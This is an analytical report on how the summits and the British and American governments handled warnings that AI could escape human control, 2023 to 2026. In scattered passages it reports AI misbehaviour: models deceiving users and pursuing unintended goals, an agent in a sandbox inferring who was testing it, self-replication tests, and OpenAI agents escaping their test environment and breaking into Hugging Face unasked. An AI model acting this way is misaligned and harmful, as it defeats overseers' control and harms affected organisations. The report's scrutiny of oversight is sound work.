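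Several groups welcomed the change of direction for different reasons. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, praised Vance's speech as a rejection of precautionary regulation in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. Linda Griffin of Mozilla, which makes open-source software, told Tech Brew (2025) that people had framed open-source AI as a risk a year earlier, but that leaders now recognised openness as essential to safety and competition. The Tech Policy Press essay *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* went furthest, dismissing the risks named at Bletchley, including issues of control, as "far-fetched" and regretting that the United States and Britain had not signed a statement that would have helped to push such fears aside for good.

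Bengio disagreed about the timing. He wrote on X that science showed major risks on a timescale that required leaders to take them "much more seriously", and that the summit had missed the chance to do so (Axios, *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, 2025). His safety report had just come out, but Vance did not mention it.

Amodei also called Paris a "missed opportunity", but he agreed with Vance about a good deal. In a statement published by Anthropic, he first called for democracies to lead in AI and keep authoritarian states from using it for military dominance. He then raised a danger that Vance had left out, citing the experts' report on "loss of control" scenarios and Anthropic's own research, which had found that models can deceive users and pursue unintended goals if developers do not train them very carefully. He wanted governments to help outside evaluators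 measure AI's risks, including those from autonomous systems, and to make companies disclose their safety plans, which more than 16 companies had made by then.

Vance could answer that Anthropic was the sort of company he had warned about. Brundage shared the worry about industry capturing its regulators, but he argued that people outside the large companies were giving the same warning, and that company heads had little to gain from raising the alarm under the new administration. He also thought the experts' report was well protected from industry influence. His reply is partly persuasive. A self-interested person can give a true warning, so Vance's suspicion is a reason to examine how a rule is designed, but it is not evidence about whether AI could escape control. Amodei's proposals would still need checking for their effect on smaller rivals, and Brundage accepted that some existing approaches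 were too bureaucratic.

Others doubted that Vance meant what he said about incumbents. In the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, academics observed that the administration was retreating from tough antitrust enforcement and that the Paris statement, which the United States had declined to sign, called for avoiding concentrated markets. Not all of Vance's critics wanted more talk of catastrophe. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, welcomed the shift away from existential threats but still thought the summit had failed.

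### New Delhi

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, on 18 and 19 February 2026. It organised the discussion around seven subjects, including skills, science, energy efficiency and wider access to AI. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the declaration appeared late that Saturday, a day later than most people had expected, with 88 endorsements from countries and international organisations. The copy on an Indian embassy's website lists 89, and *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on the Indian information portal Vikaspedia, lists 91. The United States, China, Britain and Russia all endorsed it.

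The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) does not contain the words "safety", "risk", "control" or "oversight". Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", the participants recognised the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and agreed that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remained important. The other items they noted, from a collection of technical tools to guidance on retraining workers, were all voluntary or for reference.

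| Statement | Words on control, alignment or oversight | Participants | US | China | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent"; "appropriate human oversight" | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | "capability or propensity to evade human oversight"; "misuse or misalignment"; "meaningful human oversight" | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
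| Paris, February 2025 | None | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | None | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, on the embassy's list | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Lost belief or different hosts?

A general loss of belief in the warning is unlikely to explain why control disappeared from the statements, because most of the same governments kept signing them. Of the 29 parties to the Bletchley Declaration, 23 signed in Paris, and all but Nigeria and Türkiye are on the embassy's list for New Delhi. France under Macron agreed to the passages on control at Bletchley and Seoul, then hosted a summit whose statement had none less than nine months after Seoul. In the meantime, the experts' report had, if anything, strengthened the scientific case for the warning.

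The hosts' interests fit the record better. Britain wanted to lead on safety, France wanted investment, and India wanted poorer countries to share in the benefits of AI. Specific agreements are also harder to reach at a summit of more than 100 countries than at a small one. Vance's speech cannot have caused the omission, because the Council of the European Union (2025) had circulated the Paris statement for adoption on 7 February, four days before he spoke. American pressure behind the scenes is possible. Ó hÉigeartaigh relays a report in *The Times* that Washington had ruled out any reference to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. But the final statement refers to both the environment and the United Nations, so if Washington did make those demands, the organisers ignored two of them.

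The Biden administration agreed to the Seoul paragraph, and the Trump administration took office eight months later, so Vance was not publicly reversing a position of his own.

But the host could not have dropped the subject so easily if other governments had objected. OpenAI executives told Axios that leaders in private meetings asked more about getting data centres built in their countries than about safety. The executives had an interest in saying so, since OpenAI wants to build data centres, but the public speeches had a similar emphasis. Britain came closest to refusing to sign because of the missing material, but its complaint was about national security and did not mention control. If many governments had been deeply worried in 2023, at least a few would probably have insisted on keeping a sentence they had already accepted twice.

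The statements are therefore poor evidence that governments stopped believing the warnings, mainly because the early statements were poor evidence that they had believed them. A government could accept the Bletchley sentence or leave it out without consequence. The thresholds that ministers planned at Seoul would have been a better test, since they would have required governments to make decisions, but the Paris statement contains no thresholds.

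Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against trying to restore the subject in India. He argued that mixing extreme risks with development and inclusion would dilute the results, and that governments should handle extreme risks in a separate, narrower process that Washington might find easier to accept. He also thought a major security incident involving a powerful model might make governments pay more attention. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face five months after the New Delhi summit.

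## How far did the British government take up the warning, and how far did it retreat?

Seven months before Britain hosted the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government gave almost no attention to the idea that AI could escape human control. In a white paper of March 2023, it asked existing regulators to apply five broad principles, such as fairness and transparency, in their own fields. It proposed no AI regulator and no immediate legislation. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* reports that the government justified this by citing flexibility, agility and the need to encourage innovation. The white paper mentioned existential risk from AGI only in passing, as an example of the unlikely but severe dangers that officials should watch for.

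### Sunak takes up the warning

On 24 May 2023, eight days after Altman's first testimony to the Senate, Sunak met Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei at Downing Street. Their joint statement listed disinformation, national security and existential threats among the risks they had discussed. The following week all three executives signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Sunak said his government was looking at the matter very carefully. In June he announced the summit. He also chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had published an essay in April against the race to "God-like AI", to chair a new taskforce with £100 million to spend.

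In its second progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce described itself as a "start-up inside government" on a mission from the prime minister. It had recruited Jade Leung from OpenAI and Rumman Chowdhury from Humane Intelligence, which tests AI systems. Some of its 11 partner organisations were expert in deceptive behaviour by AI, so Hogarth's team was looking beyond misuse from the start.

In late October the government published a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, in which officials treated loss of control as a separate category. They wrote that it could happen if people gradually handed important decisions to AI systems, or if the systems themselves acted to reduce human control. In a companion paper, government scientists wrote that they had too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI, although many experts thought it very unlikely.

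Sunak presented these papers at the Royal Society on 26 October. He said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI "completely", and he quoted the sentence on extinction. But he also said that people need not lose sleep over this, that he did not want to be alarmist and that some experts thought it would never happen. He said Britain would not rush to regulate, because nobody could write sensible laws for something governments did not yet understand. Instead he announced an AI Safety Institute (AISI), which grew out of the taskforce, so that companies would no longer be the only ones testing their own models.

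The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that developers' own safety research had no common standard of quality, and that only governments could test for some national security dangers because the tests required very sensitive knowledge. Ministers also expected to make effective rules only once they understood the technology better. On that view, the institute was a first step towards regulation. In February 2024 Sunak's ministers accepted that every country would eventually need AI legislation, but they had set no date for it when they lost the general election in July.

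### Who persuaded whom?

The timing suggests that the heads of the AI companies influenced Sunak. His government's public language changed on the day he met them, and they then endorsed the warning he quoted in October. But he was hearing the same thing from people with a smaller commercial stake. Geoffrey Hinton had resigned from Google at the start of May, and Hogarth had published his argument before the Downing Street meeting. Without a public record of what Sunak's visitors told him, outsiders cannot tell whose argument changed his mind, or whether he was already looking for a subject on which Britain could lead.

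Critics thought the companies had chosen the summit's subject for Sunak. On 30 October 2023 more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, a digital rights charity, wrote to him that the summit was a closed-door event that focused too heavily on remote existential risks and left out the workers and communities AI was already affecting. Others questioned Hogarth's investments in AI companies, although the government said he had agreed to sell his stakes in those building the largest models. Journalists also pointed to advisers and funders connected with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that gives high priority to preventing human extinction.

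These objections are more relevant to the government's remedy than to whether the danger is real. Bengio and Hinton had no product to protect and gave the same warning as the companies. But Sunak relied on the companies' agreement to let a public body test their models. No law required them to allow the tests or to act on the results. Altman had just asked American senators for a licensing system, so Sunak could have asked for more than he did.

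The complaint has persisted because of the career of Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped Sunak organise the summit. He wrote the next government's AI plan and advised its prime minister. After the Hugging Face breach in 2026, a committee expressed concern, in a letter published by the UK Parliament, that he had accepted a global lobbying role while chairing ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious research. The committee also asked ministers whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

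### The law that Labour promised

In the 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models, which was more than Sunak had offered. Yet the King's Speech in July, which sets out a government's legislative programme, contained no AI bill, only an intention to seek "appropriate legislation". In November Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said a bill would come within the next year.

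The government's priorities were clearer in January 2025, when the prime minister, Keir Starmer, launched Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan. Its 50 recommendations were mainly about data centres, computing power and the use of AI in public services. Starmer said Britain would test and understand AI before regulating it, much as Sunak had said fifteen months earlier. On 29 January Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, enclosing the *International AI Safety Report*. The letter began with the "bold new AI blueprint to accelerate growth" and mentioned safety as a foundation for it.

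The plan still covered safety. ControlAI, which campaigns against developing superintelligence, says that in its response to the plan the government promised to turn AISI from an advisory body into a statutory one. With legal powers, the institute could have demanded access to models, but ministers had not kept the promise by the end of 2026.

Press reports in February 2025 said that ministers had delayed the frontier AI bill because they did not want to diverge from the Trump administration or deter investment. By June Kyle was planning a larger bill that would also cover copyright, which musicians, publishers and AI companies were fighting over in Parliament, and this pushed legislation into 2026 at the earliest. A minister who still believed the warning could have accepted either delay, because a small country gains little from a law that drives companies away, and a broad bill might attract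 more votes. But both times the government treated something else as more urgent than the frontier rules.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement on 11 February 2025, complaining that it gave too little practical clarity on global governance and neglected national security. Three days later, at the Munich Security Conference, Kyle renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. He said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

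Kyle's examples were all cases of misuse, and many people reasonably inferred that the government had lost interest in the danger of AI escaping human control. But in a letter about the institute, which he placed in the libraries of both Houses of Parliament, Kyle cited the report led by Bengio and told legislators to consider that risks might come not only from malicious people but "from the models themselves". He wrote that nobody knew the full extent of these risks, and that a country putting AI into its economy and critical infrastructure must not ignore them.

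Fewer people read a letter in a parliamentary library than a press release, so Kyle had little to gain by including the point there. That makes the letter some evidence that he believed it, although an official at the institute may well have drafted it. He evidently thought misuse was the better argument to make in public, three days after the American vice president had derided hand-wringing about safety.

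### What AISI went on doing

The institute continued to work on misalignment after it changed its name. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside researchers studying how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to keep control of them when they do not. Its partners included Canada's safety institute, Amazon and Anthropic. The fund is small compared with what AI companies spend, but its purpose is evidence that the government still cared about more than criminal use of AI.

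The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers autonomy alongside chemistry, biology and hacking. The institute tested models for skills that precede more dangerous abilities, and for the capacity to speed up AI research and to copy themselves on to other computers. It used simplified tasks for the last two. Two of the newest models succeeded on more than 60 per cent of the self-replication tests. However, the researchers had seen no model try to replicate of its own accord, and they doubted that an attempt would succeed in real conditions.

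In a House of Lords exchange on 26 January 2026, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a Labour peer quoted the institute's warning that the worst case could be a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" and urged the government to start talking to other countries about controls. The minister replied that the government listened to the institute's research and took it very seriously.

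In April the AI Security Institute described a test with more immediate implications. Its staff ran the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep a program from learning about or affecting anything outside. Despite precautions against leaks, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of a timeline of the institute's research. An agent that can work out who is testing it may be able to behave differently under test. The result also showed how hard it is to seal a test environment, and three months later OpenAI's agents escaped from theirs.

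The institute also found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had improved significantly at simulated cyberattacks with many steps. Liz Kendall, by then technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, drew public attention to that kind of finding in *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), an open letter to business leaders dated 15 April. They wrote that new models could find weaknesses in computer systems, work that had previously required rare expertise. They described attackers with better tools, not agents acting outside their instructions.

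AISI's funding and staff also grew. When Hogarth started in 2023, the government employed almost no specialists. By October 2026 the institute had more than a hundred technical experts. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth as much. That implies about $80 million a year for AISI. In the autumn of 2026 the government added £120 million, as LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI* reported.

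Ministers can therefore fairly be said to have retreated in their public statements in 2025, and Labour to have retreated from its own manifesto. But the institute gained staff and money, and kept studying the danger that ministers had stopped emphasising. There was almost no legislation to retreat from, because Sunak, although his speech was more alarming than Kyle's, had proposed no obligation that Labour could repeal.

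### A new prime minister and two committees

Andy Burnham, also Labour, became prime minister in July 2026. On 20 July, the day before OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, he promoted Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister responsible for AI opportunities, to Minister for Artificial Intelligence with the right to attend Cabinet. The post is shared between the Cabinet Office and the business department. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights welcomed the promotion as a sign of the subject's new prominence and called for a law.

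The committee, which has members from both Houses, had spent a year mainly on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions made by AI. Its report of 14 September asked for an AI bill and a single regulator. The committee also pointed out that nobody in Britain had the power to test an AI system before release or block a dangerous one, since developers deal with AISI voluntarily. Loss of control was a smaller part of its case, but it warned of systems that override their instructions, citing the July breach as an example. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* lists the development of AGI and superintelligence among the committee's proposed prohibitions, with the details to follow a public consultation.

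Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, was already promoting a ban on superintelligence. The day after the report appeared, Stan (2026) wrote in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to support the ban. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

That month Burnham was also asked in the Commons about a warning from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI threatening the human species within ten years at more than 10 per cent. The prime minister acknowledged "risks to national security". Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked him about a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The two stories came close together, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.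 If the *Financial Times* was right, the British government could not insist on examining the product of a company whose staff were warning of extinction.

Ministers kept their options open. On 23 September Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He denied having written to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before. Two weeks later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. The disagreement over risks goes back to at least 2023, when the Open Rights Group told Sunak that he was too preoccupied with remote dangers. By December 2026 the group was complaining to Burnham that he overlooked human rights. The group and Sobel both wanted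 a law, but for different reasons.

### The factory inspectors

*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) is the minister's fullest account of the government's approach. Speaking at Imperial College London on 12 October, he promised machines that "leave us, human beings, in charge" and said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." He recalled that nineteenth-century laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when the state created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He argued that laws are useless without institutions that have the expertise to apply them, and presented AISI as one.

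The comparison with the factory inspectors also weakens the minister's case, because they had a law to enforce and AISI, despite its more than a hundred experts, does not. Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, asked whether his new pledges went far enough. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder.

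Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee responded on 18 November with *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. The government has no power to obtain a model before release, to require reports of incidents or to halt a dangerous system, and no rules govern what companies do with models before releasing them. The last gap matters most for loss of control, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested and were not on sale. Developers had assured the MPs that they would never release an unsafe model, but each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether it has met it.

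The MPs wanted an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Under the bill, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, ministers would decide what risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules, with powers to pause high-risk training and to delay or suspend a service. This separation would let AISI keep working with companies without having to punish them.

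There are good reasons for ministers to hesitate. The committee itself acknowledged that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models beyond Britain's legal reach. A British power to stop training would mainly affect Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, and any foreign companies that choose to train models in Britain. No regulator can recall a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download. Narayan argued in October that Britain could not be an "isolated island". Companies also share unreleased models with AISI voluntarily, and they might share less with a government that threatened them.

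This last argument is the weakest, because voluntary access is least reliable when a company has something to hide or disagrees with the institute's findings. Britain could also make pre-release testing a condition of selling to British customers, wherever a company trains its models, though some companies might then launch elsewhere first. The argument that governments must understand AI before regulating it is weaker than it was in 2023, because the institute has now had three years to study AI.

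The government has also stayed close to the companies it might have to regulate. LBC reported that OpenAI and Anthropic would put up to £200 million into a new biosecurity laboratory, alongside £100 million from the government. The laboratory has a sound purpose, developing medical defences against new diseases, but it gives ministers another reason to stay on good terms with both companies.

The Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) complained that the government had missed its 14 November deadline for replying to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. When ministers did reply, they did not commit to a dedicated AI bill or a statutory oversight body, or agree to put AISI on a legal footing. They said they would keep the existing framework under review, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

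### Burnham's warning

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, that the world was at a "tipping point". He had asked AISI to publish a letter that its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, had written to him the day before. De Zoete had been Sunak's adviser on AI in 2023. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. The directors wrote that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months".

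The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the directors' central judgement that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they remained "highly uncertain". They knew of no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Sunak had called complete loss of control an extreme and very unlikely outcome. Three years later the government's specialists considered it possible "on the current course", and Burnham, as prime minister, repeated their view as the basis of his policy. He added that it was "not all doom" and that he did not wish to be alarmist.

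This was a stronger statement than any British minister had made before, and Burnham attached some commitments to it. He created a Cabinet committee on AI under his own chairmanship. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Budget had put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of public services. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027, and he wants its leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety that November. He proposed four guardrails:

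- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The second and third are close to what Byrne's committee wanted to put into law. Burnham has asked the companies to do these things and offered them AISI's help. He conceded that the world could not wait for the summit in November 2027, but the legislation he promised in the meantime was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It will require hospitals, energy and water suppliers, data centres and other essential services to protect themselves better and report serious attacks within 24 hours. These duties fall on the organisations an AI agent might attack, not on the company that built the agent.

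## How has the Trump administration answered the warning?

Donald Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and it defined those models to include any that might evade human control or oversight through deception. This requirement had lasted less than fifteen months. The repeal is poor evidence of what Trump thought about the risk of losing control of AI, however, because Republicans had promised it in their 2024 platform on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas.

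Since then, Trump's officials have mostly described AI as a competition that China could win and a weapon that criminals and foreign governments could use. They have rarely discussed AI that acts on its own, although in some documents they have called for systems that people can understand and control.

### A new name for the safety institute

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with companies, test their models for "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons, and look for back doors in foreign models. That September it reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average twelve times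 as likely as agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on.

Britain renamed its AI institute four months before Lutnick renamed the American one, and Peter Kyle told Parliament at the time that risks might also come from the models themselves. Lutnick's announcement included no such statement. CAISI kept staff who could test frontier models, though on a far smaller budget than the British institute's.

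### Vance, Sacks and Kratsios

In his Paris speech, JD Vance had discussed only dangers caused by people. In May 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said that he did not know, and that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

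He had also read *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In one of its endings, misaligned AI kills nearly everyone. Vance evidently knew the warning and did not ridicule it, but he seemed more troubled by what AI would do to the way people relate to one another. He thought the Catholic Church was better placed than Washington to offer moral leadership on AI. In his reply to Douthat, he made the race argument tentatively, saying he could not see how one country could risk a pause alone but not claiming that a pause would be wrong.

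David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI until March 2026, was more dismissive, writing in August 2025 that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that the pessimists had expected one model to improve itself rapidly, leave its rivals far behind and become a godlike superintelligence, but that several companies had models of similar ability and people still had to prompt them and check their work. Two months later he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening legislators into rules that would hurt smaller rivals.

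Sacks was right that no company had taken a runaway lead, and competition among the leaders was still close a year later. His point about human prompting has held up poorly, since OpenAI's agents kept joint projects going for days in July 2026 without anyone directing them. Loss of control also doesn't require one model to be far ahead of the others, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face only had to be good enough at hacking to get past that company's defences.

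Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, has argued mainly about who should have authority over AI. He told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of it.

### The Action Plan's pages on control

On 23 July 2025 Trump announced a plan to speed up AI development. According to NOTUS, a Washington news site, he said America had started the AI race and was "going to win it". In the plan's introduction, Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the national security adviser, called it a "roadmap to victory".

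The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), cited here from AGORA's unofficial copy, acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, which makes any given system's behaviour hard to predict. It recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, work with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on interpretability, which means finding out what happens inside a model, and on AI control, which in the research literature means methods of keeping a system from doing harm even if it is misaligned. It also calls for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

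All this seems at odds with the public dismissal of safety, but the plan's stated reason was military usefulness. An army cannot rely on a system it cannot predict. An official can therefore want research on controlling AI without believing that AI might escape control, and the research would be useful either way. The recommendation had no budget of its own, and the plan gave more space to the danger of losing the AI race than to any other danger.

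Trump addressed a different danger at the UN General Assembly that September. He promised that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system. He said AI could be "one of the great things ever", but "it also can be dangerous". In that part of his speech, the threat was people who make pathogens, and he presented AI chiefly as a way to catch them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists children, communities, creators, free speech, innovation and workers, but not loss of control, as the subjects of the legislative framework he released in March 2026.

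### The June 2026 order

By the spring of 2026 the hacking ability of new models had changed the administration's position. Anthropic had limited its Claude Mythos model to a small group of trusted partners. Trump postponed an order on frontier models in May and signed it on 2 June. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts asked companies for 90 days of access to their models before release and the final version asked for 30. PPC Land (2026) described the order as a reversal after 17 months, since Trump was reviving a review of advanced models that he had abolished.

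The resemblance to Biden's order is limited. Under Executive Order 14409, which Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives in full, the government reviews models in these steps:

1. Officials develop a classified set of tests of models' cyber abilities and a threshold for concern.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects military networks, decides whether a model crosses the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model".
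3. The developer may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer together select the partners who get early access, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Trump specified that nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Elsewhere in the order, he set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute patches, and he directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers.

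The dangers he named were external threats, theft of American technology by adversaries, and crime. A model would need hacking skills to escape its developer, so the NSA's tests would measure part of the relevant ability, but not whether the model is inclined to use those skills against instructions. The order names the commerce department's standards agency, where CAISI sits, only as one of the bodies to consult, and does not name CAISI itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for legislators, accordingly describes an order that treats AI as a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack.

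Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026), though OpenAI's Chris Lehane added that safety frameworks should continue to develop "through democratic institutions". A second directive that month, on AI in national security, called for systems that are robust, steerable and controllable. Its notion of control includes a commander's confidence that a system will follow orders, which is only part of what safety researchers mean by control.

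### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June, ten days after Trump disclaimed any licensing power, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States, from two frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it had to disable both models for everyone within hours. The government let a defined set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls entirely on 30 June.

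These dates come from a letter that five Democratic senators sent to the administration on 4 August. The office of Sen. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, published it in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The senators wrote that the department first cited an undisclosed security concern and later described it as a narrow jailbreak, a way for a user to get round a model's safeguards. The concern was therefore about misuse, probably by foreigners.

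The senators objected to how the administration had intervened, not to intervention itself. They complained that companies could not tell what standard they had to meet, which agency would judge them or how to appeal, and that Congress had to guess how the powers it had delegated were being used. They also used the argument about racing China against the administration, warning that customers who feared losing American models overnight would switch to Chinese ones. A Chinese AI laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the June order, they wrote, and Hugging Face had needed a Chinese model to investigate its break-in because American models refused to help. A short-lived rise in one share price is weak evidence about customers' choices, and the refusals at Hugging Face came from the companies' own safeguards. But the senators' basic complaint is sound, because even a firm that wanted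 to comply had no published rule to follow.

The episode also suggests that Washington can act quickly. But an export control restricts who may have a technology, so Anthropic could in principle have kept running both models internally with American staff. Such a control would do little about a model misbehaving in its developer's own data centre. The senators raised that danger when they asked for action on "misalignment in the models themselves" as well as misuse.

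### July and September

OpenAI admitted on 21 July that an AI had acted without instructions. Two days later an unnamed White House official said Kratsios had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). That day, members of the House proposed a law that would let federal officials shut down dangerous models.

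In June, a possible jailbreak led the government to withdraw two models within hours, but after an actual break-in by AI agents, officials promised only to monitor. They had some excuse, since OpenAI had already contained the agents. The June order also gave them little to use. Its review takes place before models are released to partners, but these agents attacked during internal testing. Its section on crime covers people who use AI to break into computers, not AI that does so unasked.

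The next public step came on 29 September, when Trump invited nearly two dozen technology leaders to lunch at the White House to discuss AI's risks. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the arrangement as, in effect, letting the industry police itself.

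Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying the aim was to give people confidence that the technology "works in the way we intended", which is close to the definition of alignment. An auditor who could examine internal test runs might have caught the missed signals before the July breach, but one who checked only whether a company had followed its own procedures might not have. The companies choose how much to show auditors.

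### Everything becomes super intelligence

On the day of the lunch, Trump also signed the White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which tells federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in official communications. He had complained about the word "artificial" when he launched the Action Plan fourteen months earlier. The order does not mention any danger. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* attributes a political purpose to it, citing a poll in which 71 per cent of Americans wanted stricter AI guardrails and 73 per cent opposed a new data centre in their community. Trump later said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, would make the term mandatory, but The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super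 intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule could face a free-speech challenge.

For now, "super intelligence" means whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, which includes spam filters. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) called the change needless and confusing. It also makes it harder to tell what officials believe, because researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds people, and the most serious warnings are about that kind of AI. An American official who speaks of "the risks of super intelligence" may now be talking about ordinary AI, such as a chatbot that helps with tax fraud.

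### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Its three vice chairs are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office (Riley, 2026, *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*). Vance and the defence and treasury secretaries also have roles, and Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice are outside advisers. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

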